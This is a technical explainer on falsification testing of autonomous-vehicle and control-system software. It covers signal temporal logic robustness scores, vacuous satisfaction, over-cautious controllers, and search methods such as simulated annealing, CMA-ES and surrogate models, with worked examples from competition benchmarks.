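# Falsification and adversarial scenario search for autonomous controllers: finding unsafe and over-cautious behaviour in simulation

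## What is being tested, and why ordinary testing misses it

Falsification is a method of testing the software that controls a moving machine, such as the planner of a driverless car or the collision-avoidance system of an aircraft. A search program runs the software in many simulations, varying the circumstances, and stops when the software breaks a written requirement. The method grew out of work on electronic circuits and control systems, and researchers have since applied it to cars and aircraft. Most of that work looks for unsafe behaviour. A controller can also be too cautious, like a car that waits at a junction long after it could have gone. A search can look for this fault too if it measures progress as well as safety.

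### A car on a slip road

Suppose a driverless car is on a slip road, the short lane that leads onto a motorway. It has about 200 metres to speed up, find a gap in the near lane and move into it. A lorry is coming up in that lane.

The *controller* is the software that turns the car's observations into actions. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement. Some modules work out where the car is, what surrounds it and where those things will go next. A planner then produces a short trajectory, and a tracker translates it into steering, throttle and brake commands. For a car, the controller means the planner and tracker together. The car it drives is the *ego vehicle*.

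A *scenario* is one simulated situation: the map, the starting positions and speeds, and the behaviour of everything except the ego vehicle. On the slip road, it includes the lorry's speed and whether the lorry brakes, holds its speed or closes the gap. Zhong and colleagues distinguish scenarios by level of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "the car merges ahead of a lorry". A logical scenario adds ranges, such as a lorry that starts 30 to 80 metres back and travels at 20 to 25 metres per second. A concrete scenario has one value from each range. A simulator can only run concrete scenarios, so an engineer writes a logical scenario and the search picks concrete ones from it.

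The simulator moves everything forward a fraction of a second at a time. In a *closed loop*, the controller's actions change what it observes next. If the car hesitates, for example, the lorry draws level and the controller has to respond to it there. An *open-loop* test, which is more convenient, compares the planner's proposed path with a recording of an expert driver's. *CriticalScenes* (2026) explains that open-loop scores miss the feedback between the planner's actions and the scene around it, so a good score does not necessarily carry over to closed-loop driving. Half a second of hesitation has little effect on an open-loop score, because the next frame of the recording puts the car back on the expert's path, but on the slip road the same hesitation may lose the car its gap in the traffic.

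The other traffic has to react as well, since a lorry replayed from a recording will not brake for a car that was never in the recording. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) uses mostly reactive traffic to test an independent planner, which drives the ego vehicle and is treated as a black box. One other vehicle is picked by hand as the *adversary*, the general term for a simulated road user or disturbance chosen to make the controller fail. A generative model steers this vehicle in response to what the ego vehicle does. Background vehicles follow a standard car-following formula, and only pedestrians and other non-vehicles replay a log.

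A test also needs a *specification*, the written requirement to check, for instance "the ego vehicle never touches another vehicle". The *oracle* is the rule or procedure that decides whether a run passed. For this requirement, it can be a few lines of code that measure the distance between the ego vehicle and each other vehicle at every time step and fail the run if any distance reaches zero. A run that violates the specification, together with the inputs that produced it, is a *counterexample*. An engineer can replay the inputs to study the failure and later try a repaired controller on them.

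### Breaking a requirement and defeating its purpose

If the car pulls out too late and the lorry hits it, the run violates the specification and the oracle detects the violation. But the car might instead stop at the end of the slip road and stay there, because its planner requires a longer gap than motorway traffic ever leaves. Unless another vehicle hits it from behind, there is no collision and the run passes.

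Pezzè and Young (2008), in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, distinguish *verification*, which compares an implementation with its specification, from *validation*, which compares it with what people actually need. They point out that a specification describes one proposed solution to a problem, and that the people who write it make mistakes. They call a system dependable if it is consistent with its specification, as the car at the end of the slip road is, and useful if it meets its actual goals.

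The missing requirement, that the car eventually merges, is a liveness property. *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard distinction between liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, and safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. One collision refutes the safety property, but no finite simulation can refute "eventually merges", because the car might still merge after the simulation ends. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) notes that showing a liveness violation takes a formal argument, whereas a concrete counterexample is enough to show a safety violation. With a deadline, a finite simulation can refute the requirement, since "merges within 30 seconds" is false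 if the car has not merged by then. One of the survey's example formulas similarly requires a vehicle to come within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds.

The deadline is still only a guess at what the designers want. In a solid stream of traffic, waiting longer than 30 seconds may be correct, and developers who tune a controller to meet the deadline may make it force its way into traffic.

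Mehdipour and colleagues include not obstructing traffic among the rules of the road, but most of the papers they reviewed specify only safety requirements. In that literature, "safety" can also mean any requirement that some outcome never happens. "Stay in lane at all times" is therefore a safety specification, but a car that followed it could never merge. Foretellix (2025), a company that sells testing software for driverless vehicles, discusses such "spec bugs" together with reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its objective in ways its designers did not want.

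### Why more miles do not settle it

The most direct way to test a driverless car is to drive it. Waymo reports that its robotaxis have driven 271 million driverless miles, with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, 2026). An independent study of roughly 50 million miles driven by its robotaxis found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

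Those figures are good evidence about how the fleet compares with human drivers on crashes in general, but they are much less help in finding what is wrong with a merging planner. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, a car covers about 780,000 miles between crashes, and presumably few of those crashes happen on slip roads. Even the overall comparison is hard to make for the rarest outcomes. Zhong and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take more than 11 billion miles, about 40 times Waymo's total, to show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is 20% safer than the average human driver. An estimate of that size makes most sense for events as rare as deaths, since 50 million miles were enough to show a 68% difference in crashes of every kind. When developers change the planner, they also have a new controller, and the old miles are only indirect evidence about it.

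Some situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out close in front of the car, are also too dangerous to stage on a public road. Counting crashes doesn't detect over-cautious behaviour, such as a car that never merges.

Simulation removes the danger of road testing, and by 2021 Waymo had reported more than 15 billion simulated miles, according to Zhong and colleagues. But a simulator that generates traffic at random will spend nearly all its time on uneventful merges, much like road testing. Corso and colleagues warn that random search can be inefficient or even intractable when counterexamples are rare.

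### Why proof seldom settles it either

A mathematical proof would cover every case at once. The crudest way to get one is to test every possible input. Pezzè and Young consider a function that does nothing except add two 32-bit integers. It has 2^64 possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10^19, and at a billion tests per second they would take some 585 years. (The book has 30,000 years, because of a slip in converting 2^64 to a power of ten.)

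The slip road is even harder to test exhaustively. If the lorry can brake, hold its speed or accelerate, and chooses again every half second for ten seconds, there are 3^20 possible sequences, about 3.5 billion. A second lorry that chooses independently brings the total to about 1.2 × 10^19. That is close to the size of the addition problem, but each test is now a whole simulation. Real lorries have more than three options, so the actual number of sequences is larger still.

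*Formal verification* avoids this enumeration by reasoning about a mathematical model of the system, but the model has to be simple enough to reason about. Corso and colleagues note that researchers have formally verified properties of small neural networks by analysing their weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this. In 2021 Zhong and colleagues knew of no method that verified a complete driving system. Existing proofs covered one component, or a simple scenario under stated assumptions. One framework, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, lets engineers verify that a planning algorithm never causes an accident for which the ego vehicle is responsible, but it does not cover the perception modules, which usually consist of several deep networks. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) report in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical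 Systems* that formal methods continue to progress but are still limited by the complexity of the systems, the ad hoc way in which engineers build them, and undecidability, which means that for many practical systems no algorithm can settle the verification question in every case.

Even a complete proof would show only that the controller meets its specification. One could probably prove, for example, that the car at the end of the slip road never drives into another vehicle.

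### What a search can establish

Falsification gives up on covering everything. Corso and colleagues write *x* for the disturbances, meaning whatever the search may vary over the course of a run, such as the lorry's acceleration at each moment. The simulator, with the controller inside it, is a function *f* that turns *x* into a trajectory of states, and ψ is the specification. Falsification looks for a single *x* such that

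f(x) ∉ ψ,

which means that the resulting trajectory does not satisfy the specification. Nothing in this requires access to the inside of *f*. The search only has to supply inputs and observe what happens, so it works on a large neural network as readily as on a page of equations.

One such *x* is enough to show that the controller violates the specification in that simulator. The controller may not be at fault, though, because the requirement covers the car and the lorry together, and the lorry's behaviour may have made the violation unavoidable.

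A search that finds no failures does not prove that the controller is safe. Pezzè and Young call testing an "optimistic" technique because it may accept a faulty program. Corso and colleagues say that confidence in the system grows with further sampling, which seems right as long as the samples cover a wide range of scenarios. A search could run 10,000 merges without a failure, but most of them might involve lorries that brake to make room.

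### The test loop

Falsification tools run some version of the same loop. The search picks a concrete scenario, the simulator runs it with the controller, and a monitor scores the run. The search then uses the score to pick the next scenario, and it stops when it finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

A pass or fail result gives the search little guidance, because a merge that clears the lorry by 20 metres and one that clears it by 20 centimetres both pass. If the score is instead the smallest distance between the two vehicles, the search can pick out the second merge and try more scenarios like it.

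Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give a small example in which a simulated car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. Each candidate input consists of seven throttle settings and three brake settings, which the simulator interpolates over a 50-second run. Full throttle for the first three settings and none afterwards takes the car to 119.6 within the 20 seconds, so the run passes with a margin of about 0.4. Full throttle throughout takes it to 120.2, which is a counterexample. A pass/fail oracle would not distinguish the first run from harmless ones, but the small margin suggests that similar inputs are worth trying. Each attempt requires a simulation, so researchers usually compare search methods by how many simulations they need to find the first counterexample.

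The loop can also search for scenarios in which the car never merges. The score then has to measure how far the car gets or how promptly it merges, as well as how close it comes to the lorry.

### Origins

Researchers developed the parts of this loop over about seven years. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced a logic for stating requirements on continuous signals, now called signal temporal logic (STL), and a procedure that turns each formula into a program for checking a recorded signal. Maler and Nickovic tried the procedure on traces from Simulink, a modelling tool that control engineers use. Much of the logic's early use was in circuit design. Maler and Ničković later recounted in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits* that simulating a few nanoseconds of a complex circuit often took hours or days, and that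 engineers checked the results with hand-written scripts.

A monitor of that kind returns yes or no. Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas (2006) developed a numerical alternative, *robustness*, the margin by which a run satisfies or violates a formula. Alexandre Donzé's toolbox Breach (2010) could compute robustness for STL formulas, but at first it could not search arbitrary Simulink models for violations. In 2011 Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues presented *S-TaLiRo*, which could. A sampler proposes an input, Simulink runs it, an analyser computes the robustness, and the sampler uses that number to choose the next input. On a benchmark that models the heating of ten rooms, the tool found starting temperatures and an input signal that violated the required minimum temperatures. If it ran out of time without finding a violation, it returned the least robust run it had found, so that the developer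 could see where the system had come closest to failing. In 2026 Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues still describe Breach and S-TaLiRo as mature tools. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers falsification, failure-probability estimation and formal methods.

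## Writing a requirement so that a computer can measure how nearly it is broken

For "no collision", the smallest distance between two vehicles is a good enough score. Many requirements also have deadlines and conditions, such as "if the lorry brakes, the car brakes within a second", and what to measure for those is less obvious. An engineer can write such a requirement as a formula in signal temporal logic (STL), and the structure of the formula determines how to compute its robustness.

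### The language and its arithmetic

A formula starts from *atoms*, which are inequalities about the state at one moment, such as 120 − speed ≥ 0. Three operators build everything else:

φ ::= μ | ¬φ | φ ∧ ψ | φ U[a,b] ψ

Here μ is an atom, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and U means "until". The times a and b are in seconds from the moment the formula is evaluated. The other connectives are abbreviations. For example, "if φ then ψ" is short for "not φ, or ψ", and "always φ" is short for "φ never fails".

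Robustness, written ρ, follows the same structure:

| Formula | Plain reading | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| h ≥ 0 | the quantity h is not negative | the value of h at t |
| ¬φ | φ is false | −ρ(φ) |
| φ ∧ ψ | both hold | the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| φ ∨ ψ | at least one holds | the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| φ → ψ | if φ, then ψ | the larger of −ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| G[a,b] φ | φ holds at every moment from a to b | the smallest ρ(φ) in that window |
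| F[a,b] φ | φ holds at some moment from a to b | the largest ρ(φ) in that window |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | ψ holds at some moment from a to b, and φ holds until then | for each moment in the window, the smaller of ρ(ψ) there and the lowest ρ(φ) before it; then the largest of these |

The margin for "A and B" is the smaller of the two margins, because a run breaks the formula as soon as it breaks either part. The margin for "A or B" is the larger, because the run has to break both parts. A positive result means that the run satisfies the formula, a negative result means that it doesn't, and zero is inconclusive.

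"Until" is the hardest operator to read. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (Koll, Rosulek and Abbas, 2026) works through an example with four samples of a signal x: 3 at the start, 11 after 5 seconds, −2 after 7 and −3 after 10. The formula (x ≥ 0) U[4,9] (x < 10) requires x to be below 10 at some moment between 4 and 9 seconds and not to go negative before that moment. Two samples fall in that window. At 5 seconds x is too high by 1, which gives −1. At 7 seconds x is 12 below the limit and its lowest earlier value was 3, which gives the smaller margin, 3. The robustness of the whole formula is the larger of these two results, 3.

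Road rules fit this language fairly well. Mehdipour and colleagues write "slow down and come to a complete stop within 5 seconds" as slowing U[0,5] stopped. Many of the traffic rules they review have the form "always, if the premise holds, so does the conclusion".

### Where +0.4 and −0.2 come from

The earlier example of a car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds is a standard benchmark, AT1. In STL it is G[0,20](speed ≤ 120). The atom's margin at any moment is 120 − speed, and "always" takes the smallest margin in the window, so

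ρ = 120 − (peak speed in the first 20 seconds).

In the near miss that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe, the first three of the seven throttle settings are full and the rest are zero. The third setting is at 16.7 seconds and the fourth at 25, so the throttle is already closing during the last 3.3 seconds of the window. The car's speed peaks at about 119.58, so ρ = 120 − 119.58 = +0.42. With full throttle throughout, it peaks at about 120.21, so ρ = −0.21.

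In both runs the car is still gaining speed at 20 seconds, so the smallest margin comes at the end of the window. The car in the passing run exceeds 120 shortly afterwards, but this doesn't affect the score. An engineer who cares about it has to specify a longer window.

### A following-distance rule

Ramezani, Smallbone and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Two Semantics for Falsification using an Autonomous Driving Example*, test an adaptive cruise controller, which holds the speed the driver has set unless it has to slow down for the car in front. The simplest rule would be G[0,T](gap > 0), where T is the length of the simulation. They use a stricter one:

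G[0,T](gap > d_min)

where d_min is the shortest gap at which the ego vehicle could still avoid a collision if the car in front braked hard. They take its formula from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety:

d_min = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)² / 2b − v_lead² / 2b_lead, or zero if this is negative.

The first two terms are the distance the ego vehicle covers during its response time t, pessimistically assuming it is still accelerating at rate a. The third is the ego vehicle's stopping distance when it brakes at rate b, and the last is the stopping distance of the car in front when it brakes at rate b_lead. Ramezani and colleagues set t to 0.1 seconds and a, b and b_lead to 3, 2.5 and 3 metres per second squared. With both cars at 30 metres per second, the terms come to 3.0 + 0.015 + 183.6 − 150.0, or about 36.6 metres, so a gap of 40 metres has a margin of 3.4 metres.

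The stricter rule makes falsification easier because a run can break it well before the cars touch. In one run, the gap falls below d_min at around 14 seconds and the cars collide at around 22 seconds. The drawback is that a run can also break the rule without a collision.

Ramezani and colleagues used this rule to compare two ways of scoring "always". They simulated 400 combinations of the lead car's initial acceleration, from 0 to 3 metres per second squared, and its later acceleration, from −3 to 0. They scored each run by its minimum margin, the standard method, and by the *mean alternative robustness value* (MARV), which averages the margin over the run if the run satisfies the rule. The two scores had the same sign in every run.

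They differed in the corner where the lead car accelerates hard and brakes very little. The minimum gave every run there the same score, because the ego vehicle stops accelerating at its set speed of 30 metres per second, the lead car pulls away, and the margin is smallest at time zero, before the lead car's acceleration has had any effect. An optimiser that uses the minimum and starts in this corner has no slope to follow. MARV varies there, because the average depends on how quickly the gap opens.

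That is a reason to try MARV, but not evidence that it finds violations faster. Ramezani and colleagues mapped the scores on a grid but did not compare how efficiently a search would use them. The slope could also lead a search away from violations. If the lead car accelerates more gently at first, the gap opens more slowly and the average margin presumably falls, but the controller kept a safe distance in every run with an initial acceleration of 1.2 or less. The collision they show came from hard acceleration followed by hard braking.

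### How one quantity hides another

The minimum discards every moment of a run except the worst. Something similar happens when a formula combines different quantities. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, give the formulas for an annual competition between falsification tools. One of them, AT6a, concerns the same simulated car as AT1:

(G[0,30] engine speed < 3000) → (G[0,4] road speed < 35)

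If the engine stays under 3000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the road speed must stay under 35 for the first 4. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so the robustness is the larger of two margins:

ρ = max(peak engine speed − 3000, 35 − peak road speed)

Suppose the engine speed peaks at 3400, so the first margin is 400. If the road speed peaks at 30, the second margin is 5 and the robustness is 400. If the road speed peaks at 36, the second margin is −1 and the robustness is still 400. The run that reaches 36 looks much closer to a counterexample, since only the engine speed still has to come down, but both runs have the same score.

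When the road speed is 30, the second margin affects the score only once the engine's peak is below 3005. Until then, an optimiser can lower the score only by lowering the engine speed. The easiest way to do that is probably to ease off the throttle. This also slows the car, but a violation requires the car to exceed 35 within four seconds.

Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call this the *scale problem*. They point out that it makes the efficiency of a search depend on the units used. In revolutions per hour, for example, the margin of 400 would be 24,000. The problem is common because most specifications in industry have the form "always, if this trigger occurs, that countermeasure follows", which contains a hidden "or".

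Dividing each margin by its limit does not fully fix the problem, because a maximum depends on only one of its parts at a time, whatever the units. For the run that peaks at 30, the margins become 400/3000 = 0.133 and 5/35 = 0.143, so road speed now decides the score. But once the road speed passes about 30.3, the engine's margin is the larger again and road speed no longer affects the score.

Long formulas leave more room for this. Lidén Eddeland, Claessen and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, translated requirements for two Volvo models into STL. For the model of an electric motor, the formulas averaged 61 operators, and the longest had 336. Two logically equivalent formulas can also have different robustness. If an engineer first reduces a requirement to a signal that is either 0 or 1, its robustness has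 only two possible values and gives the search no guidance.

### Rules that pass untested

Another problem with the run that reached 36 is that it passed even though the car exceeded the road-speed limit. The engine went over 3000, which made the "if" clause false and gave the run an apparently comfortable margin of 400. This is called *vacuous satisfaction*. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning guided by temporal logic, gives the standard example of the requirement "always, if there is a request, a grant eventually follows", which holds on any run without requests, whether or not a grant would have followed one.

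The same can happen on the slip road. Suppose the rule is "always, if the lorry brakes, the car brakes within a second". Ten thousand passes are worth nothing if the lorry never braked. A rule such as "whenever the car is in the motorway lane, it keeps a gap of at least d_min" has a worse problem, because a car that never leaves the slip road satisfies it every time. (Formulas that combine safety with progress close this loophole.)

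Vacuous passes are easy to detect. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) derives the formula G[0,5] ¬request from the rule G[0,5](request → F[0,10] acknowledgement). The derived formula is true when no request occurs between times 0 and 5, so any run that satisfies it passes the rule vacuously. The check uses the existing recording and needs no further simulation.

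A run can break the rule "if A then B" only if A is true, so a counterexample can't be vacuous. Vacuity therefore matters most when a search finds no counterexample. In that case, the number of runs in which A was true is a better measure of how thoroughly the search tested the rule than the total number of runs.

### Changing the arithmetic

Lidén Eddeland and colleagues tested an *additive semantics*, in which more parts of the formula contribute to the score. If A and B both hold, with margins x and y, the score for "A and B" is 1/(1/x + 1/y), so margins of 3 and 1 give 0.75. A drop in either margin lowers the score, but the same drop in the smaller margin lowers it more. The score for "A or B" when both hold is x + y.

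With the additive "or" applied to AT6a and "always" left unchanged, a run whose road speed peaks at 30 scores 400 + 5 = 405, and one that peaks at 34 scores 401. The optimiser can now detect that a higher road speed is an improvement. Past 35, the road-speed part is false and no longer counts, so runs that peak at 36 and 40 both score 400.

The additive "always" combines all the moments of a run in the same way that "and" combines conditions. Two near misses then score lower than one, as they should. But a long stretch with large margins can outweigh a single very near miss, which cannot happen with the minimum.

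To see which effect is stronger in practice, Lidén Eddeland and colleagues ran simulated annealing, a standard random optimiser, 20 times on each requirement, with at most 1,000 iterations per run. As a baseline, they included a score that was 100 for every pass and −100 for every failure, with no information about the margin. The table shows, for six of their tests, how many of the 20 runs found a violation.

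| Requirement | Standard min/max | Additive | Pass/fail only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine speed reaches 2000 at some point in 40 seconds | 14 | 20 | 0 |
| In fourth gear with throttle between 45 and 50, engine speed stays below 3500 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| A rule about which gear is engaged in five time windows | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| After a gear change, the car stays in the new gear for 1 second | 12 | 4 | 13 |
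| The air–fuel ratio stays within 17% of its target | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| The output of a small artificial system stays at or above zero | 3 | 3 | 20 |

The additive score was decisive on the fourth-gear rule, which has a narrow trigger, but did badly on the gear-change rule, where a bare pass or fail worked as well as any other score. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues built the artificial system to show that margins can hinder the search. It has two inputs between 0 and 1 and fails only when both are at least 0.9. Its output is 4 when both inputs are zero, climbs to about 14 as they approach 0.9, and then drops to −8.6. An optimiser that seeks smaller margins therefore moves away from the failure. They concluded that the best score depends on both the requirement and the system, and that choosing one in advance is very difficult when the system's internals can't be inspected.

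Zhang and colleagues avoid comparing margins of different kinds by splitting "always A or B" into two searches. One lowers A's margin, counting only the moments at which B is already false, and the other does the reverse. A *multi-armed bandit* algorithm favours the search whose score has fallen further relative to its starting value. In tests on 15 requirements, multiplying one output of a model by factors from 0.01 to 1,000 made almost no difference to the results. The method assumes that A and B are each fairly easy to break separately, since otherwise there are hardly any moments to count.

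QB-Robustness, the score used by a tool called ForeSee, applies a similar idea to a whole formula. Khandait and colleagues explain that it combines margins for a chosen sequence of sub-formulas with plain true-or-false values, which avoids comparing an engine speed with a road speed. If the engine-speed part of AT6a is chosen, the score separates the two runs. The run that reached 36 scores 400, and the run that reached 30 scores infinity because the road-speed part holds and the engine speed is irrelevant until it fails. But all runs under 35 now score infinity, so the choice of part matters, and ForeSee has to find a good one by trial. ForeSee found violations more often than the older tool Breach on 25 of 30 requirements that combine several signals. It did much worse on one requirement whose parts were all hard to break, so time spent choosing among them brought no benefit.

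Other variants replace the minimum and maximum with some kind of average. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues mention smooth versions suited to gradient-based optimisation and controller design. These versions are less obviously useful for falsification, because most falsifiers treat the simulator as a black box and do not use gradients.

Koll and colleagues designed their *semi-linear* score for cases where a testing company wants to keep its formulas secret from a system's designer, and the designer wants to keep the recorded runs secret from the company. Cryptographic methods let the two compute the robustness together, but comparisons are slow under these methods, while additions take almost no time. Koll and colleagues therefore replace some of the maxima with averages and count negative margins as zero. Under their rule for "or", margins of 400 and 5 give 202.5, and margins of 400 and −1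 give 200. They proved that when the standard robustness is positive, the score is also positive and never exceeds it, and that otherwise the score is zero.

In October 2026 they reported falsification trials on models of a bicycle, a kite, a quadcopter and an F-16 fighter. They wrote three formulas for each model and ran simulated annealing 100 times per formula with each score. None of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference in how often the search found a violation (the smallest p-value was 0.066), and they found no sign that the search converged more slowly with the semi-linear score.

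This is reasonable evidence that the new score does no great harm, which is all the trials had to show. But with 100 trials on each side and success rates of around 70%, a difference of less than about 13 percentage points would not have been statistically significant. The trials also used only formulas that could already be falsified with the standard score in 55% to 90% of attempts. They did not include requirements on which the standard score fails almost completely, like the fourth-gear rule, so they do not show whether averaging helps with hidden quantities.

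Causation-based scores address a different weakness, late feedback. The minimum over a run so far changes only when the run reaches a new low, so it stays the same at most time steps. Khandait and colleagues describe CRLFal, a tool that uses the unfinished run to estimate, at each step, how much the system's current behaviour contributes to a violation. A reinforcement-learning agent receives that estimate as its reward and chooses the next input. CRLFal found a violation of AT1 in all ten of its competition trials, but it combines a new score with a new kind of search, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

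### Distance from the written rule

All these scores measure a run against a formula, and the designers could have written a different one. In the cruise controller example, suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second with 40 metres between them. The margin is 40 metres under "gap > 0" but only 3.4 metres under "gap > d_min". The controller aims for a gap of 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel, which is 52 metres at this speed, so the margin against that target is −12 metres. Ramezani and colleagues rejected the target as a specification because any braking by the lead car would violate it. They had to judge what "a safe distance" should mean, which they could not do by calculating robustness.

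The same gap affects requirements about progress. An engineer might write "merges within 30 seconds" as F[0,30](distance past the lane line > 0). The operator F ("eventually") takes the largest margin in the window, so cars that cross the line after 5 seconds and after 29 seconds can get the same score. Zhang and colleagues note that other definitions of robustness also measure time, such as how long before its deadline an event occurs. To measure promptness, an engineer has to use one of those definitions or write a different formula.

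The following-distance rule even favours over-cautious driving. When the ego vehicle is stationary, d_min is almost zero, and the gap grows as the lead car drives away. If the score is an average such as MARV, a car that stops in the middle of the road for no reason can score higher than one that follows at a sensible distance.

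## Search algorithms that look for a violation

Once every run has a robustness score, falsification becomes a minimisation problem. The algorithms differ in how they choose the next input to simulate.

### From a signal to ten numbers

A driver can move the throttle in infinitely many ways over 50 seconds. To make the problem finite, an engineer picks a few *control points*, the moments at which the search sets the signal's value, and a rule for filling in the values between them. For AT1, the speed-limit requirement, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use seven control points for the throttle and three for the brake, so a candidate input is a list of ten numbers and the search space is a ten-dimensional box. On the slip road, ten numbers could similarly set the lorry's acceleration once a second for ten seconds.

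This choice limits what a search can find. With throttle points 8.3 seconds apart, for example, no candidate contains a quick press of the pedal. The annual ARCH-COMP competition therefore tests falsification tools in two ways. In instance 1 (the *free format*), participants choose their own control points and interpolation. In instance 2 (the *fixed format*), the organisers prescribe them, usually requiring signals that hold a constant value and then jump.

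The input format can matter as much as the algorithm. AT51 requires the car to stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after changing into it. In Khandait and colleagues' 2026 results, uniform random sampling found a violation of AT51 in only 1 of 10 trials in the free format. In the fixed format it found one in all 10, after about 20 simulations on average, probably because that format's sudden jumps in throttle cause quick gear changes. For AT52, the same rule for second gear, the fixed format raised the average from 4 simulations to 74.

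### Why following the slope fails

A gradient method computes the slope of the score at the current input, then changes the input in the direction that lowers the score. Most simulators are black boxes that do not provide this slope. A search could estimate it by slightly changing each of the input's ten numbers separately, but that requires ten extra simulations per step, and the slope is often zero or points the wrong way.

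Ernst and Fejlek (2024), in *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals*, gave three examples on the same simulated car. They used CMA-ES, an optimiser that needs no gradients but searches mostly near its current position. The first requirement was that whenever engine speed reached 4770 revolutions per minute, it stayed above 1000 for the next second. Of 50 searches from random starting inputs, 12 found a violation within 2,500 simulations.

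They then joined this rule by "and" to a rule about road speed. Any input that breaks the original rule also breaks the combined one, yet none of the searches found a violation. This was probably the scale problem again, with the small margins in road speed hiding the large ones in engine speed. The last example involved the gear, which can only be 1, 2, 3 or 4, so the score was constant over large regions. CMA-ES almost always stopped at once because nearby inputs all scored the same.

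### Optimisers that need only the score

*Simulated annealing* changes the current input at random and simulates the result. If the score falls, the search moves to the new input. If the score rises by Δ, the search still moves there with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T falls over time. At T = 10 it accepts a rise of 5 about 61% of the time, and at T = 1 less than 1% of the time. The search can therefore escape a shallow local minimum early on but tends to stay in one later. It uses only its current position, so it ignores most of what earlier simulations revealed.

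ATheNA uses simulated annealing on a weighted average of the robustness and a second score that an engineer writes by hand. For AT51, the robustness has a weight of zero, so the search uses only the hand-written score, which pulls the first three throttle settings towards 35%, 0% and 50%. The ATheNA team wrote these scores after reverse-engineering the models, so the tool's results depend partly on how well the engineers understood each model.

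*CMA-ES* draws a batch of inputs from a Gaussian distribution, simulates them all and ranks them by score. It then moves the mean towards the best inputs and stretches the distribution in the directions where good inputs lie. This works well when the score function has a long, narrow valley, but where the score is flat the ranking is arbitrary.

*Bayesian optimisation* makes more use of each simulation. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the scores so far. For any untried input *x* the model gives a predicted score ŷ and a standard deviation *s*. The search then simulates the input with the highest *expected improvement* on the best score so far, f*:

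EI(x) = (f* − ŷ)·Φ(z) + s·φ(z), where z = (f* − ŷ)/s,

and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. Suppose the best score so far is 5. An input with a predicted score of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 has an expected improvement of 0.08. An input in a region that the search has hardly visited, with a predicted score of 10 and a standard deviation of 8, has one of 1.3. The search tries the second input, although its predicted score is worse, because it has a better chance of being much lower than expected.

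Fitting the model and choosing the next point take time, so *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) recommends the method when each simulation is slow to run. The method also works poorly with many control points (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026, *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*).

### Searching a cheaper copy

Some models take hours to simulate once. Surrogate methods fit a fast approximation of the system to a few simulator runs, search it extensively for a violation, and then test the resulting scenario on the original simulator. If the violation occurs there too, the search ends. Otherwise, the new run becomes training data and the cycle repeats.

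ARIsTEO learns a linear formula that predicts the next output from the last two outputs and two earlier inputs. The version in the 2026 competition starts from a single real simulation. FlexiFal, which Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) describe in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, can use a neural network or a decision tree. The tree predicts robustness from the control points. Each branch that ends in a negative prediction is a list of conditions, such as "throttle above 80 at the start, brake below 40 at five seconds", and the tool samples inputs that meet them.

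FReaK describes the system with a longer list of quantities, chosen so that they evolve roughly linearly. It can then compute all the states that allowed inputs could reach in this linear model, and an integer-programming solver picks the least robust trajectory. Kötz and colleagues object that the linear description is generally inexact for nonlinear systems, and especially poor for those with several equilibrium points. Their tool, FalConN, fits a neural network to the system's rates of change and converts it into explicit equations. These equations are differentiable, so a gradient-based solver can search them, and FalConN runs only the best input it finds in the real simulator. They report that, on benchmarks from the 2024 competition, FalConN needed orders of magnitude fewer simulations than optimisers that do not model the system's dynamics.

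FReaK's record suggests that modelling the dynamics helps a great deal. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list the best 2025 competition tool for each of 21 requirements, and FReaK is the best for 20 of them. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* that on AT6b, which limits road speed if the engine speed stays low, FReaK needed 6 simulations on average and random sampling needed 251.

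### Trees, automata and agents

ForeSee chooses what to measure as part of the search. A formula is a tree that branches at "and", "or" and the temporal operators. ForeSee uses Monte Carlo tree search to decide which branch to explore. It follows a path down to an atom such as "road speed < 35", runs CMA-ES on it for up to ten generations, and uses the result to decide which paths to search further.

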